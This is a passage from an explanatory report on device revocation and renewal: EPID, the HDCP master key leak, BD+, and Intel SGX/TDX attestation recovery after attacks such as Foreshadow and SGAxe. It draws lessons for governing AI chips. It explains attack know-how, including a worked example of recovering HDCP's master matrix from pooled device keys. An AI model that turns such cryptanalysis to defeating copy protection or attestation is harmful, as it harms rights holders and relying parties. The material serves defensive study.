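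A trace can lead to a person as well as a player. Cromwell, commenting on Princeton CITP's *AACS* post about sequence keys, also objected that the analysis ignored prosecution. Shops keep records, and paying by card links a buyer's name to the player. Another reader replied that this would only create a market for stolen players. Jin and Lotspiech's *Hybrid Traitor Tracing* describes a way of assigning keys that lets designers choose between tracing an individual user and tracing only a model of device.

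### EPID: revoking a processor without identifying it

The makers of secure processors faced this choice between privacy and tracing more directly. If each processor signed its attestations with its own key, every attestation would identify the machine that made it. Any two websites could then compare records and follow the machine's owner from one to the other.

Intel's solution for SGX was Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which its researchers Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li published in 2007. EPID is a group signature scheme, in which a large group of processors shares one public key but each processor has its own private key. A relying party can check that some member of the group signed an attestation but cannot tell which one. Intel cannot tell either, because a processor joins the group without revealing its private key.

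Each signature contains two values, B and K, where K = B^f and f is a secret number in the processor's private key. In the most private setting, B is random and changes with each signature. The arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out f from B and K, or tell whether two such signatures used the same f. The rest of the signature proves, without revealing f, that f belongs to a genuine member of the group.

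EPID can revoke a processor in two ways, depending on what has come to light:

- **The private key has leaked.** Intel adds the key to a public list. For each f on the list, the relying party computes B^f and rejects the signature if the result equals K. The same calculation works on old signatures, so anyone who kept them can now pick out all those that the processor ever made.
- **Only a bad signature is known.** Intel lists that signature's B and K. From then on, every processor in the group has to prove, each time it signs, that its own f does not produce the listed K from the listed B. The processor that made the bad signature cannot do this, so relying parties reject it, although nobody has learned which machine it is. Every honest processor has to supply one such proof for each entry on the list, so signatures become longer and slower as the list grows.

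Revoking by signature can exclude a machine without identifying it, but someone still has to know that the signature was made with a stolen key. Such a signature passes every check, so the evidence against it has to come from elsewhere, such as confidential data that turns up where it should not.

One possible sign of compromise is a single processor that appears to be in many places at once. When B is random, relying parties cannot detect this, because they cannot tell whether a hundred signatures came from one machine or a hundred. EPID therefore has a less private setting in which B depends on the relying party's name. A processor then produces the same K every time it signs for that relying party, but a different K for any other. The relying party can count how often each machine appears and refuse one that appears too often. It cannot match its records with those of other relying parties,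 however, so a thief can still escape notice by using the stolen key only a little with each of many relying parties.

How much privacy is worth giving up depends on whose machine it is. Anonymity protects a home PC user much more than it protects a company that runs thousands of servers under its own name, so the case for anonymous attestation looks weak for AI chips in data centres. Intel's later attestation system for data centres gives each processor its own certificate.

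Identifying the chip solves only part of the problem, however. Revocation works only if misuse leaves a visible trace, someone looks for that trace, and it can be linked to a device. Early AACS discs lacked most of the information needed to make that link. Individual certificates make the link easy, but misuse may not leave a trace. Film pirates have to distribute something, which investigators can download. A company that secretly breaks a rule on its own AI chips need not publish anything. Without other evidence, such as data centre inspections, a regulator might never learn which chip to revoke, even with a perfect revocation system.

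## A secret shared by the whole system: the HDCP master key

The AACS key tree works only if the licensing body alone can create new device identities. Some other systems derive all their device keys from one global secret. Anyone who learns that secret can create valid identities as easily as the licensing body can, and much faster than the licensing body can revoke them. Tracing a pirate device then achieves little, because its maker can give the next one a new identity.

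Intel designed HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) around a secret shared by the whole system. After a player decrypts an AACS-protected film, HDCP encrypts the picture again so that nobody can record it from the cable to the screen. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP), licenses the system and issues the keys.

### How two devices agree on a number

The first version of the specification, Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), gives each device a public number and a set of secret ones. The public number, called the key selection vector, has 40 bits, of which exactly 20 are ones. The secret part consists of forty keys of 56 bits each. When someone connects a player to a television, the two devices do the following:

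1. They send each other their selection vectors.
2. Each device adds up 20 of its own secret keys, choosing the positions where the other device's vector has a one. It keeps only the last 56 bits of the total.
3. If both devices have genuine keys, they arrive at the same total. They use it to encrypt the picture, and the television proves that it has the right total by returning a short value computed from it.
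4. The player checks that the television's vector contains 20 ones and is not on the revocation list.

The player then rechecks the link about every two seconds. If the signal passes through a repeater, such as a home-cinema amplifier, the repeater reports the vectors of all the devices behind it, so the player can check those too.

The two devices get the same total even though they add different numbers from different lists. The specification does not include DCP's method for choosing keys that make this work, but the system closely resembles one that the cryptographer Rolf Blom published in the early 1980s. In Blom's scheme, a central authority computes every device's keys from a secret table of numbers called the master matrix. The matrix is symmetric, meaning that its first row matches its first column, its second row matches its second column, and so on.

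In a small example, each device has three keys instead of forty. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The rows of the master matrix are (2, 5, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6).

Device *a* has the public vector (1, 1, 0), so the authority adds the first and second rows of the matrix to get its private keys, (7, 8, 5). Device *b* has the vector (0, 1, 1), so its private keys are the sum of the second and third rows, (6, 7, 10). When they connect, *a* uses *b*'s vector to pick its own second and third keys, 8 and 5, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. Device *b* uses *a*'s vector to pick its own first and second keys, 6 and 7, and also gets 2. The results match because both devices have added the same four entries of the matrix, one along the rows and the other down the columns. An eavesdropper sees both vectors but cannot work out the total without a private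 key or the matrix.

Now add device *c*, with the vector (1, 0, 1) and the private keys (3, 9, 7). An attacker who has extracted the keys of all three devices knows three sums:

- first row + second row = (7, 8, 5)
- second row + third row = (6, 7, 10)
- first row + third row = (3, 9, 7)

Adding the first and last sums and subtracting the middle one gives (4, 10, 2), which is twice the first row, so the first row is (2, 5, 1). Subtracting that row from the first and last sums gives the other two rows. Two devices would not have been enough, because two sums cannot determine three unknown rows.

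The attacker can now do anything the authority can. Suppose he invents a device with the vector (1, 1, 1), which the authority never issued. Adding all three rows gives it the private keys (8, 1, 0). When it connects to *a*, both devices compute 9, and *a* has no way to tell that anything is wrong. (Real HDCP devices would also count the ones in the vector, but an attacker can easily choose a vector with the right number.)

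### The warning in 2001

Blom knew that users could pool their keys, and he tried to make the number of colluding users needed to break the scheme as large as possible for a given amount of storage. In this kind of scheme, the number of independent devices needed to reveal the matrix equals the number of keys each device stores, which is 40 for HDCP.

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues set out the consequences in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* in 2001, when television manufacturers had not yet committed to HDCP. They did not know how DCP generated its keys, but they proved that the method did not matter. Let *u(v)* be the private keys for the public vector *v*, and *u(v)·w* the total that a device with vector *v* computes when it meets a device with vector *w*. The two devices must compute the same total, so *u(v)·w* = *u(w)·v*. If *v* is the sum of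 two other vectors, *v*₁ and *v*₂, the right-hand side splits into *u(w)·v*₁ + *u(w)·v*₂, which equals *u(v*₁*)·w* + *u(v*₂*)·w*. Adding the private keys for *v*₁ and *v*₂ therefore gives keys that produce the same totals as the private keys for *v* with any other device. Any method of generating keys that satisfies this rule amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and an attacker with enough key sets can recover the matrix with school algebra.

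An attacker needs 40 devices whose vectors are sufficiently independent. In the paper's simulations, a random set of 40 devices met this condition 29.5 percent of the time, while a set of 44 contained a usable 40 in 94 percent of cases and a set of 50 did in 99.9 percent. Since devices reveal their vectors to anyone who connects to them, an attacker can check whether his set is suitable before opening any of them. Once he has the private keys, he can recover the matrix in a few seconds on a desktop computer.

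The attacker did not necessarily have to open any devices, either. A manufacturer could license 10,000 key pairs from DCP for $16,000, or $1.60 each. Crosby and colleagues noted that DCP was therefore selling a large portion of its master secret to every licensee. A bigger matrix would have helped only a little. Raising the threshold to 10,000 devices would have required each device to store 10,000 keys, taking up about 70 kilobytes instead of 280 bytes, and one manufacturer's order would still have included keys for about that many devices.

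HDCP's designers told the researchers that it had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip. That ruled out the public-key systems of the time and led Intel to invent its own scheme. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have fitted in under 30,000 gates. They also considered having DCP sign each public vector, which would have stopped attackers from inventing new identities. But an attacker with the matrix could still have cloned existing devices and decrypted the traffic between them. They recommended abandoning HDCP for standard methods.

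Keith Irwin independently published the same attack. Niels Ferguson also found weaknesses but did not publish them because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that AACS LA later used against websites. The industry still adopted HDCP. Intel counted several hundred licensees by 2010, and in 2011 almost every television and flat computer screen with an HDMI or DVI socket used it.

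### The matrix appears online

In September 2010 someone posted the master matrix on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and linked to it on Twitter. The whole secret was a 40-by-40 grid of numbers, about 11 kilobytes in size. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Intel had tested the numbers and found that they produced working device keys. According to TechSpot, Intel did not know who had posted the matrix or how they got it. Someone could have extracted keys from about 40 devices, as the 2001 paper described, bought keys under a licence, or had inside access to the matrix.

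Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explained that the leak defeated both HDCP's encryption and its device authentication. Anyone who could see two devices exchange their vectors could now compute the devices' private keys and decrypt the picture, and anyone could build a device that passed as licensed.

DCP still had its revocation lists, which it signs and the studios distribute with their films. *Apparatuses, Systems, And Methods For Renewability With Digital Content Protection Systems*, an Intel patent application by Devanand (2013), describes a list format that works for devices with different versions of HDCP and different amounts of storage. According to Crosby and colleagues, the licence allowed DCP to revoke a device if its private keys had leaked or if the US National Security Agency asked. This system was designed for the occasional stolen key set. There are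 about 138 billion 40-bit vectors with 20 ones, and every one of them was now a usable identity. Each entry on the list takes five bytes, and the original format has room for about 3.3 million. A list of all the possible vectors would fill 689 gigabytes and would also revoke every legitimate television.

An attacker who only records the signal on the cable never presents a vector to the player, so there is no identity to revoke. A pirate device could also use a real television's vector, and revoking that vector would cut off the television's owner.

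DCP could not choose a new matrix either, because devices with keys from different matrices cannot agree on a total. In the small example, suppose the authority changes the middle entry of the matrix from 3 to 4 and gives *b* new keys, (6, 8, 10). Device *b* now computes 3 when it connects to *a*, which still has its old keys and computes 2. The new matrix would have worked only if every player, amplifier and screen had switched to it at the same time. After the WinDVD leak, by contrast, AACS LA could replace one product's keys without affecting the rest.

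### Did hardware costs and the law limit the damage?

Intel argued that HDCP would remain effective. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, said in Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* that the company did not believe anyone could use the key in software. An attacker would therefore have to build hardware, and Intel was ready to take legal action against anyone who sold it. This view was common. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) contrasted HDCP with CSS, which a free program could defeat, and suggested that the threat to HDCP would come from black-market manufacturers, perhaps in China.

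Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) describes how Tim Güneysu and a final-year student, Benno Lomb, bypassed HDCP with about 200 euros' worth of parts, although Intel had said that making a compatible chip would be complex and expensive. They used a board with a reprogrammable chip to decrypt the signal between a Blu-ray player and a television and send the picture to an unprotected screen. The work was done for a degree thesis. Also in 2011, in bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, the hardware designer Andrew Huang presented an open-source device that used the master key and was already on sale to the public.

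The law had more effect, at least on some people. In a talk published by bunniestudios, Huang called devices that strip out HDCP "legally risky" because of the DMCA, and he chose a different use for the key that avoided some of the risk. In 2016 the hardware seller Ace Deal agreed to pay $5.2 million to settle a lawsuit over such devices, withdrew them from its shop and accepted a ban on selling similar ones, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). The DMCA also survived a court challenge centred on HDCP, according to the Hudson Institute, which supports the law.

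Other sellers were harder to stop. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) listed fourteen products that LegendSky, a Chinese company, was openly selling online under the HDFury name more than five years after the leak. The plaintiffs had tested three and found that all of them output unencrypted video. LegendSky countersued. It said that its devices only converted newer versions of HDCP to older ones, that the HDCP licence permitted this, and that its customers included Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*. TechRaptor reported that the parties settled out of court, so no judge decided who was right.

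Even so, there is little sign that the leak caused much piracy of high-definition discs. The main reason was probably that pirates had simpler alternatives, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum noted, rather than either of the reasons Intel gave. Attackers had been breaking AACS since 2007, and a pirate who decrypts a disc gets the film in its original compressed form. The signal on the cable is uncompressed, so a pirate copying a two-hour high-definition film would have to capture about a terabyte of raw pictures in real time and compress them again.

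The situation may have changed with ultra-high-definition (4K) streaming, where the source was better protected. In November 2015, 4K copies of Netflix and Amazon programmes began leaking, soon after new HDFury devices went on sale. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* said it was not clear how the pirates had made the copies, so the timing only suggests a link. A link would make sense, because a broken cable system does a studio little harm when pirates can copy the disc, but much more once the cable is the easiest place to attack.

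Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, expected the leak to make little difference to consumers. He argued that HDCP was less a security system than a way to shape the electronics market, and he correctly predicted that large manufacturers would keep taking licences. Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP) had more than 550 licensees by the end of 2015, and it revised its *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) more than thirteen years after the leak. A manufacturer that wants to sell to large shops cannot easily do without a licence, even if it could make its own keys, but this kind of control works only on companies with business to lose.

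### HDCP 2: a certificate for each receiver

DCP had published a replacement, version 2.0, in October 2008, almost two years before the leak, and updated it in 2011 and 2012. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2012), the specification for version 2.2, replaces the matrix with standard public-key cryptography.

Each receiver, such as a television, has its own public and private keys, mathematically unrelated to those of other receivers. It also has a certificate, signed by DCP, that contains its public key and a 40-bit identity number. When a player connects to a receiver, the player checks DCP's signature and looks for the identity number on the revocation list. The player then picks a random 128-bit secret, encrypts it with the receiver's public key, and sends it to the receiver. The receiver must also answer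 a message within 7 milliseconds, which should stop anyone from relaying the film to a distant screen over the internet.

Under HDCP 2, an attacker who extracts the private keys of 40 televisions gets only those keys. DCP can revoke them all, and the attacker cannot create another valid key without DCP's signature. HDCP 2 still has a central secret, DCP's signing key, but taking devices apart reveals nothing about it. The signing key is therefore much easier to protect than the matrix, though its theft would be just as serious. The same applies to any key that signs licences for AI chips.

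The new version still relies on a shared secret. Every HDCP 2 device contains the same secret 128-bit number, the global constant, which it uses to encrypt or decrypt the picture. This is the only secret a player has to hold, so anyone who extracted it from one device could build an unlicensed player. They could not pass off a device as a licensed television, because that requires a signed certificate. A leak of the global constant would therefore do far less damage than the leak of the matrix.

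The early versions also had flaws, two of which the cryptographer Matthew Green described in August 2012 in *Reposted*, a post on Cryptography Engineering. To save time, devices could store the secret from one session for use in later ones, and an attacker could recover this stored secret without extracting a key from either device. He might then decrypt recordings he had made of earlier sessions. The other flaw let an attacker defeat the distance check. Both arose partly because devices did not verify all the messages they exchanged when setting up a connection. Martin Kaiser had already confirmed the first flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone, although Green, who had worked from the published specification, at first thought that no products used it. Alon Ziv, of the security company Discretix, had found the second flaw before Green did.

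Green took his post down for about three weeks so that manufacturers could respond, and DCP issued version 2.2 in the meantime. He thought the changes appeared to fix both problems, "at least in new devices". DCP only had to correct the rules for exchanging messages, which it could do without replacing any secrets or invalidating anyone's certificate. But the new specification does not fix televisions that follow the old one.

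### Keeping the old equipment working

Televisions and set-top boxes last for years, and their owners expect them to work with new equipment. A commenter on Princeton CITP's post about the leak, who said he developed HDMI products, doubted that cable and satellite companies would recall their boxes for an HDCP upgrade when they had committed to using them for ten years or more.

DCP therefore had to let old and new devices work together. Version 2.2 devices must accept devices with versions 2.0 and 2.1, which have the flaws that Green described, but the specification forbids a player to store session secrets for a 2.0 receiver. This limits how long a stolen secret is useful. Version 1 uses entirely different cryptography, and a product brief from the chipmaker AMD says that version 2.2 is not backward compatible with version 1.4. To connect the two, the specification defines converters that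 use one version on the input side and the other on the output side.

Converters are useful to anyone with an older screen, but only the leaked matrix protects their version 1 output. The dispute with LegendSky mattered because, even if its devices only converted version 2.2 to version 1.4, as the company said, a pirate could attach a second device and decrypt the result. Güneysu had predicted in 2011 that the weakness would persist for years because of backward compatibility.

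The industry responded by dividing films between two versions of HDCP instead of replacing the equipment. According to AMD's brief, version 2.2 generally protects ultra-high-definition films, while version 1.4 protects older material at lower resolutions. DCP and Warner Bros. told the court that version 2.2 was the only widely adopted protection for ultra-high-definition video sent to a screen. Viewers who wanted the new format had to buy a new television anyway, so the studios could require the stronger version without disabling equipment people already owned.

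Fifteen years after the leak, however, new equipment still supports version 1 devices, whose keys anyone can compute. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025), a reference list for encrypted video on the web, includes every version from 1.0 to 2.3.

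## Restoring trust by replacing code and keys

DCP could write better rules for new televisions, but without renewability it could not change the televisions people already owned. Revocation shuts a compromised device out of the system without repairing it, whereas renewal repairs the device and lets it back in. Both were used for WinDVD in 2007, when Corel issued an update and AACS LA revoked the old keys.

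That repair was improvised, and it depended on WinDVD running on PCs that could download an update. Two other systems were designed to make such repairs routine. BD+ used Blu-ray discs to deliver new code to players. Intel's SGX lets a patched processor compute new keys that an unpatched one cannot.

### A new program with every film

BD+ grew out of the "self-protecting" content that Kocher and colleagues proposed in 2003. They objected that existing players stay the same after the sale while attackers keep learning. Revoking keys does not solve this, because it only excludes players whose keys have leaked. If a pirate instead exploits a faulty device driver or captures the film after the player has decrypted it, there may be no key to revoke.

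Kocher and colleagues wanted to move the rules for decoding a film from the player to the disc. Every player would contain a virtual machine, a simple standard computer simulated in software, and every disc would carry a program to run on it. The program could check the player's model, its software version and the type of screen connected to it, and then determine whether and how to decode the film. When attackers found a weakness, the studio could write a program that worked around it for the next release. Kocher and colleagues thought this would always give the studio an effective response. The design also moved the work of security from the manufacturers to the studios, which had the most to lose.

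Independent Security Evaluators compared this design with AACS in 2005 and concluded that AACS was not enough on its own. They worried most about a class break, a single discovery that defeats every device of a kind, because AACS LA could not stop one without revoking honest owners' players. A disc program could respond more gently by patching that model's firmware, asking for an authorisation code or reducing the picture quality. The evaluators called the proposal to prevent class breaks through strict engineering rules for manufacturers "dangerously insufficient", because every manufacturer would have to get every model right.

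They also thought the disc's program would help even without revocation, because a thief who extracted a title key would still have to work out what the program does and reproduce it, then start again for the next film.

The design is weak because an attacker who controls the machine running the program can feed it false answers. Independent Security Evaluators suggested measuring things that are hard to fake, such as how long the drive takes to find a place on the disc. An attacker who extracted a player's keys and imitated the player perfectly in software would still pass the checks. The evaluators thought this extremely unlikely, but they expected any one program to stop attackers only for a limited time.

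### How BD+ fared

BD+ made the disc's program hard to skip. Before pressing a disc, the studio overwrote scattered pieces of the film with random data and hid the original pieces in the program, which supplied them only after checking the player.

According to the developers' own account in Rambus' *About SPDC*, they put BD+ on more than 100 Blu-ray titles. They sold the business to Macrovision in November 2007 for $45 million plus warrants, because producing the disc programs had come to need much more attention than a research firm wanted to give.

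In July 2007 the analyst Richard Doherty predicted that BD+ was unlikely to be broken for ten years. Eight months later, in March 2008, SlySoft, the company that kept defeating AACS, announced that its AnyDVD HD program could now remove BD+. The announcement, published by CDRLabs, quoted Doherty's prediction.

The designers had planned for such a defeat, and new versions followed. SlySoft also broke the second version, which was only slightly changed. TechSpot reported that the third version stopped SlySoft for about a month in the winter of 2008–09, although SlySoft had expected to need until February.

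The studios then began writing a different program for every disc master. A Slashdot user, IamTheRealMike (2009), reported in *BD+ Resealed Once Again* that this achieved little at first. SlySoft's customers sent in log files from each new film, and the company usually supported the film within days. A later set of programs worked better, and by July 2009 there were 19 films that nobody could decrypt. Volunteers working on a free alternative had not got past the previous winter's programs, so only SlySoft was still keeping up.

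That lead did not last either. By October 2009 a second copying program could copy every BD+ disc released by then, and in 2013 volunteers published an open-source library for decrypting them.

BD+ still gave the studios more time than key revocation, which had given them none in May 2007 and August 2008. Its versions went unbroken for between a few days and about eight months, and the better ones covered the weeks when a new film does much of its business. This required constant programming work from the studios, and each new program protected only the discs that carried it. IamTheRealMike explained in the discussion that the programs examined a player closely only if someone had compromised it, and left it alone once its firmware was fixed. A player could therefore be readmitted after repair, but only if the manufacturer wrote new firmware and the owner installed it. One commenter with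 a $300 player said that being told to look for a firmware update "doesn't cut it".

### Enclaves and the keys behind them

SGX is designed to protect software from the owner of the machine it runs on. In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. The images arrive encrypted. The code that decrypts and analyses them runs in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor prevents all other software, including the operating system, from reading. The rest of the service runs outside the enclave.

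Before customers send the enclave a decryption key, they need evidence that it is genuine. They get it through attestation:

1. While the enclave loads, the processor computes a measurement of it, a short value that would change if anyone altered the code.
2. The processor puts the measurement in a report, along with the security version numbers of the parts that protect the enclave. These numbers rise with each security fix.
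3. A special enclave written by Intel, the quoting enclave, signs the report with the machine's attestation key.
4. The customer, who is the relying party here, checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the expected software, and decides whether the version numbers are recent enough.

*TEE*, an Intel presentation (Anati, 2016), explains how a machine gets its attestation key. At the factory, Intel burns root secrets into processor fuses that nobody can rewrite. The processor computes its working keys from these secrets. It uses one, the provisioning key, to prove to Intel's server that it is a genuine Intel processor. It can then register an attestation key, which under the original scheme was an anonymous EPID key. Another working key, the sealing key, encrypts data that an enclave stores on the machine's ordinary disk. Intel's software uses a sealing key to store the attestation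 key, so an attacker who steals that sealing key can also get the attestation key.

### Why old code cannot compute new keys

If the processor always computed the same keys, a patch would do little after a theft, because the thief would already have the patched machine's keys. SGX therefore includes the security version number in the key computation. According to Anati, newer code can compute the sealing keys of older versions, so it can still read old files, but older code cannot compute the keys of newer versions.

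This can work with a chain of one-way functions, similar to the one that produces the labels in AACS. Suppose version numbers go up to 10. The processor starts with a secret for version 10 and applies the function to get the secret for version 9, then again for version 8, and so on. It gives version 6 of the code only the secret for version 6. That code can compute the secrets for version 5 and below, but it cannot reverse the function to get the secret for version 7.

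Suppose version 6 has a flaw that version 7 fixes. An attacker who stole the machine's keys while it ran version 6 cannot compute its version 7 keys, so he cannot pose as the repaired machine when it registers a new attestation key.

The rule also works against a dishonest owner. He might install version 7, obtain a new attestation key, and then go back to version 6 to steal that key through the old flaw. But the machine sealed the new key under version 7, and version 6 cannot open it, so SGX does not have to stop him from reinstalling the old code.

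Intel's solution is neater than Corel's because Intel sends out only code, and each processor already holds what it needs to compute its new keys. Corel had to deliver new secrets inside a program that attackers could download and study.

### TCB recovery, step by step

A system's trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In SGX, it includes the processor, the processor's microcode (internal instructions that carry out its more complicated operations), and Intel's own enclaves. TCB recovery is Intel's process for patching these parts and showing relying parties which machines have the patch.

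1. **Someone finds a flaw.** If it is in software or firmware, Intel can correct it directly. Nobody can change the circuits of a processor after sale, but Anati noted that new microcode can get around many hardware faults.
2. **Intel writes and signs an update.** It also raises the version number of the part it has fixed.
3. **The machine's owner installs the update.** Some microcode can be loaded while the operating system is running. The owner then has to close every enclave, update the version number and start the enclaves again, presumably because an enclave that was already running may have leaked something. Other fixes need new BIOS firmware from the computer's manufacturer, and a restart.
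4. **The processor computes new provisioning and sealing keys.** Under EPID, it contacts Intel's server and registers a new attestation key. In the system that Intel now uses for data centres, Intel issues a new certificate for the processor instead.
5. **Intel publishes new reference data.** Relying parties compare the version numbers in an attestation with this data. A machine without the update comes out as "out of date".
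6. **The relying party decides what to do.** It can refuse the machine, accept it for a while, or send it only less sensitive work.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* sets out the timetable for the fifth step. Relying parties can request new reference data on the day Intel discloses the flaw, but they don't get it by default until 12 months later. Intel has explained that changing the default immediately could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users. A cautious relying party can reject unpatched machines on the first day, which no film studio could do with unpatched players. One that keeps the default settings waits a year, more than three times as long as AACS LA took to put the WinDVD revocation on discs.

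### Foreshadow and SGAxe

In 2018 the paper *Foreshadow* showed that an attacker could extract all the keys that matter for SGX attestation. The attack exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting on instructions before it knows whether it should run them. Using software alone, the attack could read an enclave's secrets from the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Because the flaw was in the processor, writing enclave code carefully did not prevent the attack. *Foreshadow* extracted keys from Intel's own enclaves, forged attestations and ran enclaves that Intel had not approved.

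The paper reported that the stolen attestation keys affected "millions of devices". EPID's anonymity probably explains the number, because a forgery made with one stolen key could have come from any machine in the group. Intel could have revoked only the keys the researchers extracted, but any keys that other attackers had secretly taken would have remained valid.

Intel replaced the keys of the whole group. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, described the recovery. New microcode cleared the relevant cache whenever the processor left an enclave, so no secrets remained there to read. Intel raised the security version number, which gave patched machines new sealing and provisioning keys. Intel's attestation service then stopped accepting the old EPID group, and a machine had to register a new attestation key before relying parties would trust it again.

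Two years later researchers stole the private attestation keys again, taking them from Intel's quoting enclave and using them to sign false attestations. According to Windows Report's *Test attack exposes Intel SGX security vulnerabilities*, their attack, SGAxe, got past all the countermeasures Intel had in place. Like the earlier attack, it read data from the processor's cache, but through a different flaw. Intel therefore had to replace the attestation keys again.

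When The Hacker News (2020) reported on SGAxe in June 2020, Intel had already distributed microcode to fix the underlying flaw but had not yet carried out the TCB recovery that would invalidate all the earlier attestation keys. The microcode protected patched machines from new key thefts, but relying parties would still accept attestations signed with keys stolen before the patch. Only replacing the keys could make attestations trustworthy again.

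Both recoveries finished at different times for different machines and relying parties. A machine had recovered once its owner had installed the microcode and it had registered a new key. This might happen within days in a well-run data centre and never on a neglected PC. A relying party was safe once it refused the old keys, even if most machines did not yet have new ones.

In both cases, the mechanism restored trust in processors that had lost their attestation keys, as Intel had designed it to do, and nobody had to replace a chip. But SGAxe also showed that the repair lasts only until someone finds another flaw of the same kind. Costan and Devadas had warned before either attack that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on SGX for this sort of work.

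### Recoveries since 2024

Researchers stole SGX's attestation keys again in 2022 through a flaw called ÆPIC Leak. TCB recovery has become routine. The table shows the five most recent recoveries in Intel's guidance, which covers the processors Intel still supports.

| Recovery | Disclosed | Security advisories | Examples of what was wrong | What owners had to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | February 2024 | 5 | Data left behind in registers; a fault in the debugging interface | Microcode, in some cases only through the BIOS |
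| 18 | September and November 2024 | 7 | Leaks through power readings; a way around a defence in TDX | Microcode, BIOS modules or the TDX module |
| 19 | May 2025 | 4 | A fault in how the processor predicts the next instruction | Microcode, plus BIOS modules on one server family |
| 20 | August 2025 | 6 | Errors in the code that checks a machine's configuration | Microcode or the TDX module |
| 21 | February 2026 | 2 | Reads and writes outside the permitted memory in TDX | The TDX module |

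That makes 24 advisories in two years. Few machines needed all the fixes, but an operator with several generations of processors would have had to patch something in nearly every round.

Intel can also make mistakes in the reference data. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on the company's forum, reports that Intel's service gave relying parties data that required a BIOS update on machines where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Owners who had done everything necessary could not get the best result. The error affected only relying parties that had asked for the new data early, so the delay before the default changes also gave Intel time to correct it.

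### The same process in TDX

Intel's newer system, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. TDX is supposed to keep the customer's data safe even from the hypervisor, the program the cloud company uses to manage its virtual machines. Much of the protection comes from the TDX module, which is software signed by Intel.

TDX uses the same kind of version numbers and the same recovery process as SGX. Because the TDX module is software, Intel can often replace it without new microcode, and if the hypervisor supports it, the cloud company can install the new module without restarting the machine. TDX also checks at startup that the version numbers of its parts meet a minimum. This check, called rollback protection, stops a device from returning to older, vulnerable firmware.

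TDX still depends on an SGX enclave to sign its attestations, so an attacker who steals that enclave's key can forge them even if TDX itself has no flaw.

A review by Google and Intel shows the process working on a serious fault. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of the TDX module that can move a running virtual machine from one computer to another. That and other new features had added nearly 35,000 lines of code. The reviewers found five vulnerabilities, one of which let the hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel had fixed all five by the time the review was published, and there was no evidence that anyone had used them against Google's customers.

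Recovery 21 requires the fixed versions of the module. Intel disclosed that recovery on 10 February 2026, but its default reference data will not reflect it until 10 February 2027. Until then, a relying party that has not requested the newer data may accept a machine whose module still has the flaws. Swidowski and colleagues say that customers can have another company check attestations but must decide for themselves what to trust.

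In August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware to fix further TDX vulnerabilities that it rated as high severity. As with SGAxe, Intel published microcode for a separate flaw in its Xeon 6 server processors before the TCB recovery, which it was still planning.

### What a repaired machine has already lost

A valid attestation from a patched machine is evidence only of its present state. If an attacker copied a hospital's images through the old flaw, he still has them after the recovery, and the new attestation would not show the intrusion. The hospital can change its passwords and encryption keys, but it cannot make the images secret again.

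Files that an enclave sealed before the patch are also at risk, because both the new and old code can read them and an owner may be able to restore the old code. Anjuna therefore advised re-encrypting stored data with keys that only a patched machine can compute. This protects the new copy, but an attacker who kept the old file can still open it on a machine running the vulnerable version.

Recovery also depends on whether an update can fix the flaw. After Foreshadow, a microcode update could address the flaw by clearing a cache, but a microcode update cannot change the design of a processor's memory encryption. Attackers have since obtained attestation keys by tapping the wires between processor and memory.

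A leak of the root secrets in the fuses would be the most serious case, because the processor computes every later key from them. An attacker who knew them could compute the keys for version 7 as easily as those for version 6, so raising the version number would not help. In 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted such secrets from older Intel processors. Lauverjat concluded in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the extracted secrets were still encrypted and therefore unusable. If someone obtained them in usable form, Intel could stop trusting the affected processors but could not replace their root secrets.

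## Devices that stay out of date, and the cost of shutting them out

A security update protects the machine that installs it, but it protects the whole system only if relying parties also refuse machines that lack it, because an attacker can choose which machine to use. If an attacker can buy an old PC, leave it unpatched and still receive the system's secrets, updating a million other PCs does little to protect those secrets.

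Refusing out-of-date machines mostly harms honest people. A relying party can see that a machine is out of date, but it cannot tell an attacker who avoided the update from a customer who never heard of it, or whose computer's manufacturer never released it. A company that refuses every out-of-date machine loses paying customers.

*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail website for a study published in November 2022, describes how this problem affected Intel's SGX. The researchers surveyed the known attacks on SGX, recording which processors each one affected, what it leaked, and whether Intel or the enclave's developer had to fix it. They then checked how long computer makers took to release updates for six of the flaws. They also tested two systems already in public use, the film player PowerDVD and the blockchain Secret Network.

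### Waiting for a BIOS update

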